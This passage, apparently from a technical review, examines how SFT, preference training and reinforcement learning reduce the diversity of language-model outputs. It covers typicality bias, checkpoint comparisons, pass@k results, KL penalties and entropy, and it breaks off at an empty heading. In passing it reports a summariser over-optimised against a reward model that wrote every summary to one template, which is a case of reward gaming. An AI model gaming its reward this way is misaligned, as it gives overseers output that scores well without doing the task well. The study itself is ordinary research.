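To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether people rated the answer with the higher average log-probability per token as more helpful. With Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality, α was 0.57 ± 0.07; with GLM 4.5 Base it was 0.65 ± 0.07. An answer more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the within-pair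 differences was rated more helpful about 59% of the time, instead of 50%.

A broader check used five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four more datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figures came from a set of summaries that people had compared, and with so few pairs 51.6% is not clearly above chance. GPT-4 made the choices in another dataset, so the 57.5% to 60.2% found there cannot directly reflect human psychology. The broader check did not control for quality. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and more probable.

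The size of the effect on a trained policy is harder to establish. The fitted α applies to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.003 on the total. If the reward model reproduced the bias exactly, γ would be 1.03 at β = 0.1, 1.29 at β = 0.01 and almost 4 at β = 0.001. The same annotators could therefore have almost no effect on diversity in one training run and a large effect in another, depending on β.

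The abstract of the conference version of *Verbalized Sampling* still gives the bias a "central role" in mode collapse. The dataset tests support the weaker claim that many preference datasets favour typical text. Zhang and colleagues also show that a different prompt can restore much of the lost variety, but a prompt may do this whatever caused the loss. Measuring how much the bias contributes to mode collapse would require training otherwise identical models on preference data with and without the bias, then comparing their outputs.

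Other evidence suggests that the bias is at most one cause among several. The model that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to write 1 or 2 came to write only one of them without any preference data, and clipping can lower entropy even when rewards are random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for a uniform choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. It attributes this to instruction-following post-training. Such training usually begins with SFT on example answers, so some of the repetition may be present before training on preference data starts.

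## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

When developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training, researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see at which stage the outputs became more alike. This shows when diversity fell but not necessarily why, since a new stage usually changes both the data and the method. Researchers also need to know how the developers trained each model, and the best-known early comparison was based on a mistaken account of that training.

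### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

In the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher writing as janus compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, often giving each token a probability above 99%. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on other numbers. Other wordings changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, but that number usually had a probability between 10% and 70%.

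janus also changed the reply about bugs partway through and let the model continue. The text usually accommodated the change for as long as it had to, then returned to the same ending, that each person must decide whether bugs are real.

Raising the temperature did not restore variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they followed the same template until they turned into nonsense. An invented example shows how this can happen. The favoured token has a probability of 99.59%, four sensible alternatives have 0.1% each, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01%. Raising the temperature to 1.9 increases the total probability of the sensible alternatives from 0.4% to about 4%, but it increases that of the unsuitable tokens from 0.01% to more than 50%.

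The post's original title blamed RLHF for the collapse. janus added a correction after learning from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is closer to SFT, so most of the examples showed collapse without reinforcement learning. janus still attributed two cases to RLHF. In one, a summariser that OpenAI had optimised too far against a reward model wrote its summaries to a single template, spelling mistakes included. In the other, a model's stories kept ending in wedding parties.

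A 2023 reply on the same forum argued that there was no good evidence that RLHF causes more collapse than SFT. It compared text-davinci-002 with its actual base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not share the preference for 97, and the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the other two across four prompts. One commenter objected that next-token entropy can fail to capture similarities between texts, since a model's wording can vary even if all its stories end with a wedding party. The commenter also found text-davinci-003's poems much more uniform than text-davinci-002's.

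Neither side had more than a handful of prompts. A larger test, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), used three datasets of choices for which the correct probabilities are known. Chat models had on average 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits less entropy than their base versions on the three datasets (a fair coin toss has one bit). Their entropy was between 42% and 55% of what the correct probabilities would give. Comparing base and chat models cannot show whether SFT or reward training caused the drop.

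### Summaries before and after PPO

Kirk and colleagues trained their own models, which avoided the uncertainty about how the models were trained. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

When the models summarised the same post repeatedly, the PPO model's outputs were much less diverse than the SFT model's in both n-grams and embedding distance. The measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after PPO, but the difference was far smaller. OPT models of five sizes showed the same trends.

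Across different posts, best-of-16 was at least as diverse as the SFT model on the first two measures, although it used the same reward model as PPO. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the drop in diversity. The comparison is not quite fair, because best-of-16 is a mild form of optimisation. Its output distribution has a KL divergence from the SFT model's of at most log 16 − 15/16, about 1.8, and PPO may have moved the policy further.

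The result also applies mainly to short texts. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect this is because their measures are suited to outputs of about a sentence. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which distorts most diversity scores.

They then raised the KL penalty, expecting diversity to rise and quality to fall somewhat. Quality did fall, but the outputs for a single prompt also became less diverse. Diversity must eventually rise as the penalty increases, because an infinitely strong penalty would leave the policy identical to the SFT model, which is more diverse. Perhaps the penalties they tried were too weak to show this, or the runs stopped too far from the optimum for the formula to predict their diversity.

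These experiments did not measure the base model's diversity, so they cannot show how much of it SFT had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues measured the change in diversity at each stage for a series of models trained in a controlled setup. Karouzos and colleagues cite that work as finding that the loss in creative tasks occurs at the reward stage. For reasoning tasks, they cite *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which found that pass@k fell during SFT and did not recover with reinforcement learning.

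### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that such disagreements come from the training data. They compared 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. Two of the training lines, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning:

- Think learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked solutions from two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
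- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several versions of GPT.

The third line, RL-Zero, consists of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture of these.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, general instructions, stories and contested topics. For most tasks the researchers used 500 prompts, with 16 outputs each, and they deleted Think's reasoning so that the scores described only final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score:

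| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT, while a large part of Instruct's came at DPO, and the two models ended up about equally diverse. DPO removed less diversity from Think partly because Think had less left, but it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% for Think and 37% for Instruct.

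The averages hide large differences between tasks. At DPO, Instruct lost 63% of the base model's diversity in predicting the output of code, but gained 21% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the scores reported by Karouzos and colleagues, Think lost more diversity than Instruct at SFT on 13 of the 15 tasks, not on all 15 as their text states. Instruct lost more on IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and WildBench (difficult requests from real users).

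On most open-ended tasks, outputs became more varied in vocabulary but less varied in meaning. For summaries of Reddit posts, the n-gram score EAD rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.78 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.35 to 0.16. In mathematics, both measures usually fell. Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 distinct outputs in 16 to about 1.8. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although a GPT judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

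Think's diversity fell most on three tasks, where it was 78% to 80% lower than the base model's. The tasks used XSum, a set of news summaries; factual questions that invite a common misconception; and PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. Even so, pairs of Think's answers on PRISM contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

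Sampling settings do not explain these losses. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model was more diverse at 1.0, so comparing the models at 0.6 slightly understates the losses.

They also made the Think models answer at once, to test whether writing out the reasoning first narrows their answers. They report that this never restored diversity, which is true for most tasks but not, by their own scores, for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries also got much worse. On the news articles, the judge preferred Think's summary to the reference summary 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. The extra variety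 may therefore be largely variation among poor summaries.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of correct answer

Part of the loss is harmless, because it comes from making fewer mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore also scored the correct outputs on their own. For the base model and the final Instruct model, the embedding distances were:

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs only | Share of the drop that remains |
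|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 62% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 65% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.33 → 0.16 | 91% |

The last column shows the drop among correct outputs divided by the drop among all outputs. The paper's own percentages are similar except on MBPP, where the figure is 38%. Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was in wrong programs, whereas most of the variety lost on IFEval was in answers that already met the instructions.

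The base model's figures for correct outputs come from a different mix of problems, because a problem counts only if the model solves it at least twice. These are probably the easier problems, which may allow fewer different solutions. If so, the table understates how much the diversity of correct answers fell.

The narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and 7 for the Think model without its reasoning. The Think model's correct answers were half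 as diverse as the RL-Zero model's.

### What the Olmo comparison cannot separate

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so Instruct's SFT raised average diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. The −38 in the table is the net result of both rounds of SFT. This is evidence that SFT can restore diversity, but it doesn't show how training on Instruct's data would have affected the base model directly.

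Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss to its having only two teachers. But only Think's SFT data contains written-out reasoning, only Instruct's teaches the model to call external functions, and the preference pairs also differ. Isolating the effect of the number of teachers would require varying it while keeping everything else fixed. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) varied the range of sources behind synthetic training data and found that more diverse sources helped preserve the breadth of a model's outputs. This finding makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't show that it accounts for the difference between Think and Instruct.

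The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity when it starts from a base model, because most of these models had learned little, and a model that training has barely changed will keep its diversity. On GSM8K they gave correct answers 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, and judges found their stories no better than the base model's.

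After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model had a single-attempt success rate of 66.5% on HumanEval, up from 1.6% for the base model. The 1.6% figure is doubtful, since a separate count in the same paper puts it at 18%. The trained model's outputs were slightly more diverse overall than the base model's, but its correct outputs were less diverse, with an embedding distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12. This suggests that correct answers can become less diverse without SFT or DPO, but it is only one model on one task.

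Karouzos and colleagues also rank the rewards. They report that RL-Zero kept 99% of its diversity when trained to follow instructions and 88% when trained on code. Much of this gap comes from one task, predicting the output of code, where the instruction-trained model was twice as diverse as the base model. The model trained longer on code also kept at least as much diversity as the first code model on every summarisation, instruction, story and contested-topic task. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that stricter rewards reduce diversity more.

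### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning stage of Think and Instruct used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. In theory, this objective does not prevent a loss of diversity. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that, without the penalty, a policy can be optimal even if it puts all its probability on one of several equally rewarded outputs. Gradient ascent also favours the correct answer that is already most common. Yet average diversity rose by 4 points in Think and fell by only 5 points in Instruct.

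The theory can be reconciled with the average results because it concerns prompts on which the reward acts. Verifiable rewards do not act directly on stories or opinions, which make up much of the average. Even on mathematics problems, an update has no effect if all the sampled answers are correct, and SFT had already made Think very accurate. The clearest narrowing was on GSM8K, where the theory would predict it. Instruct's embedding distance there fell from 0.14 to 0.08 during reinforcement learning, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. Think's distance was already down to 0.05 and did not change.

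Omitting the KL penalty may even have helped Think's diversity. The reference model at this stage would normally be the DPO checkpoint, which had only about a third of the base model's diversity. Among equally rewarded answers, a KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's relative probabilities, so here it would have helped preserve a narrow distribution. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that without this pull the policy could return to kinds of answer that earlier stages had suppressed. They did not train a version with the penalty, so this remains a guess. GX-Chen and colleagues' theorem about KL-regularised objectives doesn't settle the question, because Think's objective at this stage had no KL term.

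### When fine-tuning corrects diversity

A fall in diversity counts as a fault only relative to some desired level. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, take that level from the people whose answers a model is meant to imitate. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution π over possible answers a, it is

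C(π) = Σ_a π(a)²

The collision ratio R is the model's value divided by the target's. If R is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as the people. If R is below 1, the model is too diverse. For longer outputs, the researchers replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

They ask whether SFT on a limited sample tends to push R in one direction. Let p be the target and b the average error of the fitted model, meaning its mean probabilities over many training runs minus the target's. Then

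E[R] = 1 + [ variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b ] / C(p)

where "variance" is the spread of the fitted probabilities between runs, ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared errors, and p·b is the sum of each target probability times its error. The first two terms can only raise R. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half the training runs produce a 60:40 model while the other half produce 40:60. The average is right, but every model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.5, so R is 1.04.

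The last term can be negative and outweigh the others. If people split 90:10 between two answers and a barely trained model still splits 50:50, their collision probabilities are 0.82 and 0.5, and R is 0.61. More training on the people's answers should then make the model less diverse, which is desirable because it brings the model closer to the people's split.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(p ‖ q), where q is the model. As the model approaches the target, its diversity must therefore approach the target's. But the bound is loose. If people choose evenly among four answers and the KL divergence is 0.04, the model could have as few as 2.2 effective choices. Once the divergence reaches 1, the bound rules nothing out, so it is more useful for survey answers than for essays.

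The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on responses to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their responses were too uniform. With enough data, all four ended with ratios close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides.

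This is more consistent with the Olmo results than it first appears, because SFT brings a model closer to its training data. That adds variety if the data are more varied than the model and removes it if they are less varied. If two teachers solve problems in similar ways, a model that fits their outputs perfectly will have just as little variety. The result does not carry over to DPO or PPO, whose objectives do not train the model to match the distribution of the data.

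### Style and chat templates

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, studied 17 models and concluded that RLHF does not worsen the familiar style of AI writing. The study counted 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each one's frequency in model outputs by its frequency in human text. Only four pairs of models bear on the effect of training. Their average ratios were:

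| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. A few extreme features dominate these averages (headers account for over four fifths of OLMo's 104.6), so the test could easily miss a real effect. According to Mahapatra, only the two Llama models had gone through RLHF, and their averages moved in opposite directions. The data are too limited to show that RLHF leaves style unchanged.

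These results are also compatible with the finding of Kirk and colleagues that PPO made summaries more alike, because a model could use headers at exactly the human rate and still give the same answer every time, or overuse them in very different answers.

Differences in the prompt can also affect a before-and-after comparison. Developers train chat models with a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models usually receive plain text. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the loss of diversity to the template itself.

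The random-number experiments in *Mysteries of mode collapse* also suggest this. When the prompt imitated a Python session about to print a random integer, text-davinci-002 spread its probability even more evenly than davinci did. The spread was much less even when the same code appeared inside a chat. The model could evidently still produce varied numbers, but seldom did so in the format that its training had associated with helpful answers. If researchers use the chat template only for the trained model, they measure the combined effect of the training and the template.

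## Training experiments that reward correct answers

Researchers can study the cause of a loss of diversity more directly than released checkpoints allow by running the reinforcement learning themselves and comparing the model before and after training. Most such experiments use mathematics or programming problems, because a program can check the answers. In these experiments, training generally makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, but results differ on whether the trained model solves more or fewer problems than before when given hundreds of attempts.

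### What a right-or-wrong reward predicts

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward on a problem is ρ, the probability of a correct answer, however the model divides ρ among correct solutions. The average of ρ over all problems is pass@1. Training should therefore raise pass@1, but the reward has no term that keeps pass@k from falling.

Pass@1 rises as much when ρ, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, goes from 0.50 to 0.51 as when it goes from 0.01 to 0.02, but pass@256 depends almost entirely on problems that the model rarely solves. If ρ on a hard problem falls from 0.01 to 0.001, pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. GRPO does little to prevent this. With eight samples and a ρ of 0.01, 92% of groups contain no correct answer, so every advantage in them is zero. Meanwhile, updates for other problems can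 change how the model answers the hard one.

Losing a solution method does not affect pass@k on problems that the remaining method solves, but it can lower pass@k on new problems. Suppose a model uses one method 70% of the time and another 30%, and both work on every training problem. Half the test problems need the first method and half need the second. Pass@1 is 50% and pass@16 is almost 100%. If training shifts the split to 99.9% and 0.1%, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@16 drops to about 51%.

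### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each model with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correctness. At a temperature of 0.6, they sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of contest problems.

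The trained models solved more problems when given few samples, but the base models overtook them once the number of samples reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 samples per problem (k = 128). The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems that combine text with images.

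Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, which shows how the gap develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics, and kept 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
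| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the pass@1 gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had gone through the training set about 29 times. Some of the loss of diversity is probably due to overfitting, which a larger training set might reduce.

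Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently surpass trained ones as k grows, but their comparison of six training algorithms gave mixed results. On MATH-500, the base model's pass@256 was 96.2%, and all six trained models scored slightly higher, from 96.4% to 97.4%. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six scored slightly higher than the base model. Narrowing at large k is therefore common in these experiments but not universal.

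Another test compared the problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In the part of a programming benchmark for which the paper lists results, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

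The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. As further evidence, they found that the base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as its own more typical answers. But this test covered only two problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is wrong. With many samples, this could overstate the ability of the base model, whose answers vary more than the fine-tuned model's. The risk is serious on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time.

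Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems on GSM8K. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without reasoning. Among the remaining rarely solved problems, the base model produced sound reasoning on five out of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model on four out of six.

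Even careful readers can miss that a correct answer was reached by luck. The paper prints as correct one of the base model's solutions to an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds the four ownership counts and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two mistakes cancel and it gets the right answer, 73. One could still accept the solution because the method is valid, but a strict grader would not.

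The base models' advantage at large k also appeared on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Lucky guesses therefore cannot explain all of the advantage.

### Reports of abilities beyond the base model

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *ProRL* (2025) and Wen and colleagues (2025) both describe trained models that go beyond their base models. *ProRL* continues the training for much longer, while Wen and colleagues count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for training on a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems.

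*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of diversity. When reinforcement learning raised pass@1, it generally raised pass@5 and pass@10 as well, and when pass@k fell, pass@1 usually fell with it. This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who typically saw the base model overtake the trained one only after tens or hundreds of samples. Ten samples are therefore too few to support the paper's broader claim that ordinary sampling captures a model's full range of valid reasoning.

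Whether an ability appears new also depends on how many samples are drawn from the base model. If the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, 1,024 samples will contain no correct solution about 99% of the time. A trained model that solves the problem half the time will then appear to have learned something new. For practical purposes it has, since no user would draw 100,000 answers, but researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether training created the solution or made an existing one much more likely.

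By late 2026, models trained with rewards for correct answers had proved major open problems in mathematics. Pass@k curves from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, often trained for only a few hundred steps, therefore do not establish the limit of what this kind of training can achieve. Small runs help isolate a cause because they are cheap enough to repeat with one thing changed, but they cannot show how strong the effect will be in a much larger model trained for longer on many kinds of problem.

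### The same pattern after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, as Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems with worked solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

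To see what had changed, they drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from checkpoints of the Gemma model. Solutions from later checkpoints had fewer different final answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps, and were closer in meaning. The model now mostly used one line of reasoning for each problem, so its attempts at a given problem nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed, depending on whether that line was right.

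A formula shows why this hurts pass@k. Let e be the average error rate and v the variance of the success rate across problems. Then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (e² + v)^(k/2)

For k = 2 the formula is exact. A model that solves each problem on half its attempts has e = 0.5 and v = 0, so its pass@2 is 75%. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same e but v = 0.25, so its pass@2 is only 50%. For larger k the formula gives only a loose upper limit. At k = 10 the limit for the second model is 97%, although its true pass@10 is still 50%.

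Dang and colleagues then continued training several Qwen checkpoints with PPO. Pass@1 improved further, but pass@k at larger k could still fall. The effect was weaker in a bigger model with broader data. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 worked solutions in mathematics, science and code, its pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 still rose, but more slowly than before, while pass@1 kept rising at the same rate.

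Dang and colleagues also analysed a simple choice among several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that both the basic policy gradient and a simplified GRPO eventually settle on a single good option if there is no KL penalty and the steps are small enough. Which good option they settle on depends partly on chance in sampling. With a KL penalty, the basic policy gradient keeps the good options in their original proportions, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts.

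### A planning task with many correct paths

In September 2025, Wang, Shen and colleagues tested this on a task where researchers can count the correct solutions. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, they built a random network of 100 points with one-way links. A very small, single-layer language model had to write out a path from a given start to a given target. It first learned from ten sample paths for each pair of points, and then trained with the basic policy gradient and a reward of 1 for any valid path.

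Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and stayed there. But the number of different correct paths among 100 samples kept falling until the model gave only one path for each pair. As this happened, its accuracy on new pairs declined.

The reward could not have directly caused the later part of this fall, because by then every sampled path earned the same reward. Wang, Shen and colleagues show that sampling noise of the kind Huang and colleagues analysed is enough to cause it. They also prove that, under this reward, the basic policy gradient is the same as SFT on the model's own correct outputs, which helps explain why both kinds of training can narrow a model's outputs in similar ways.

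GRPO, by contrast, makes no update when every answer in a group is correct. Once the model always solves a problem, diversity on that problem should therefore stop falling, apart from side effects of training on other problems. Dang and colleagues' proof that diversity collapses under GRPO assumes unlimited training time. Updates become rare as the model makes fewer mistakes, so the collapse could take much longer than any real training run.

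Adding a KL penalty to the planning task kept many more paths but lowered accuracy on the training pairs, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. The penalty keeps a rare but valid step from disappearing, but it also stops that step from becoming common. In a further experiment where some training pairs were new to the model, strong penalties slowed learning on the new pairs, while training without a penalty made the model forget pairs it had learned earlier. A small penalty weight of 0.0001 gave the best balance.

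Yue and colleagues got the opposite result on mathematics problems. With a KL penalty of weight 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without one, but pass@128 was much lower. This does not follow from either the planning study or the analysis of the optimal policy. It comes from a single comparison and may be an accident of that run, but it means a KL penalty is not a dependable way to preserve pass@k.

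### Entropy and accuracy

Many developers track token entropy during training as an early warning of lost variety. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted accuracy to entropy and proposed a steady relationship in which accuracy rises as entropy falls. They also derived a formula for how one update changes entropy, which Chen and colleagues restate in their study of random rewards. For an idealised update with a small step size η, it is

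change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(y|x), A(x, y) )

The covariance is positive when likely outputs tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Entropy then falls, because training adds probability to outputs that are already likely. If unlikely outputs have the higher advantages, entropy rises.

Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to one correct answer, 30% to another correct answer and 10% to a wrong answer. The advantages are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance is 0.14, so entropy falls. The ratio between the two correct answers stays at two to one, so all the lost entropy comes from removing the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues count this loss as harmless.

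The formula is only a first approximation and leaves out clipping, so it does not predict the changes in entropy that Chen and colleagues saw with random rewards. Accuracy did not reliably follow those changes. The formula also predicts no change once every answer is correct, but the planning model was still losing paths through sampling noise at that point.

Lower entropy can raise accuracy by itself. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that trained models directly to reduce their entropy, without checking any answers, and reported large improvements. This can work if the model's most common answer is usually right, because the training makes the model give that answer more often. It would not help on problems where the right answer is rare.

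Restoring entropy does not bring back what training has removed, either. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's. On one set of contest problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### When wording stays varied but ideas do not

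Token entropy can also miss a large loss of diversity. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, described a system that learns from records of past changes to suggest software improvements. One test used a public contest in which the goal is to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 79 past entries and then trained it with GRPO. The model proposed eight ideas for each of 28 test prompts, and a language model sorted them into five families, such as changes to the optimiser or to the attention mechanism.

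During GRPO training, token entropy fell only from 2.11 to 1.94, or 8%, and the variety of word pairs in the ideas fell by about 4%, but the entropy of the idea families fell by 24%. Before GRPO, a set of eight ideas covered 3.7 families on average, and the largest family had 3.9 of the eight. Afterwards, the ideas covered 3.0 families and the largest had 5.1. In one case, the successful change was to lower the learning rate over a longer period, but all eight of the trained model's ideas concerned attention. The model before GRPO also missed the right family, but its ideas covered three others.

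This loss has a different cause from the one in the planning task. The reward here was the score of a verifier, a network trained to predict whether a change would help, rather than a check for correctness. Some families earned higher scores on average, so GRPO tended to favour them. To test whether a more accurate verifier would help, Zou and colleagues added different amounts of random noise to its scores. The noisiest version ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55% of the time, and the most common family ended up with 49% of all ideas. That share rose to 59% at 67% accuracy and 63% at 83% accuracy. More accurate scores gave a clearer training signal, which moved the policy further towards the favoured family.

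An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its token probabilities, didn't prevent the narrowing. With the bonus, a set of eight ideas still covered only 3.0 families. A model can earn such a bonus by wording the same idea in different ways.

The test was small, with only 23 prompts that had a known successful family. The model's top-ranked idea belonged to that family nine times before GRPO and five times after. A second test used Qwen3-1.7B and 177 points in the history of the Rust compiler. GRPO again reduced diversity, but by much less. The average number of categories in eight ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.4, and the most common category's share rose from 23% to 26%.

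## Repetition within a single output

A language model can also repeat words, phrases or sounds within one output, sometimes until it reaches the length limit. Reward training can make this repetition less common if repetitive outputs earn low rewards. Training can leave the repetition unchanged or make it more common if the reward doesn't account for repetition or is too high for repetitive outputs.

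### How loops start and why they continue

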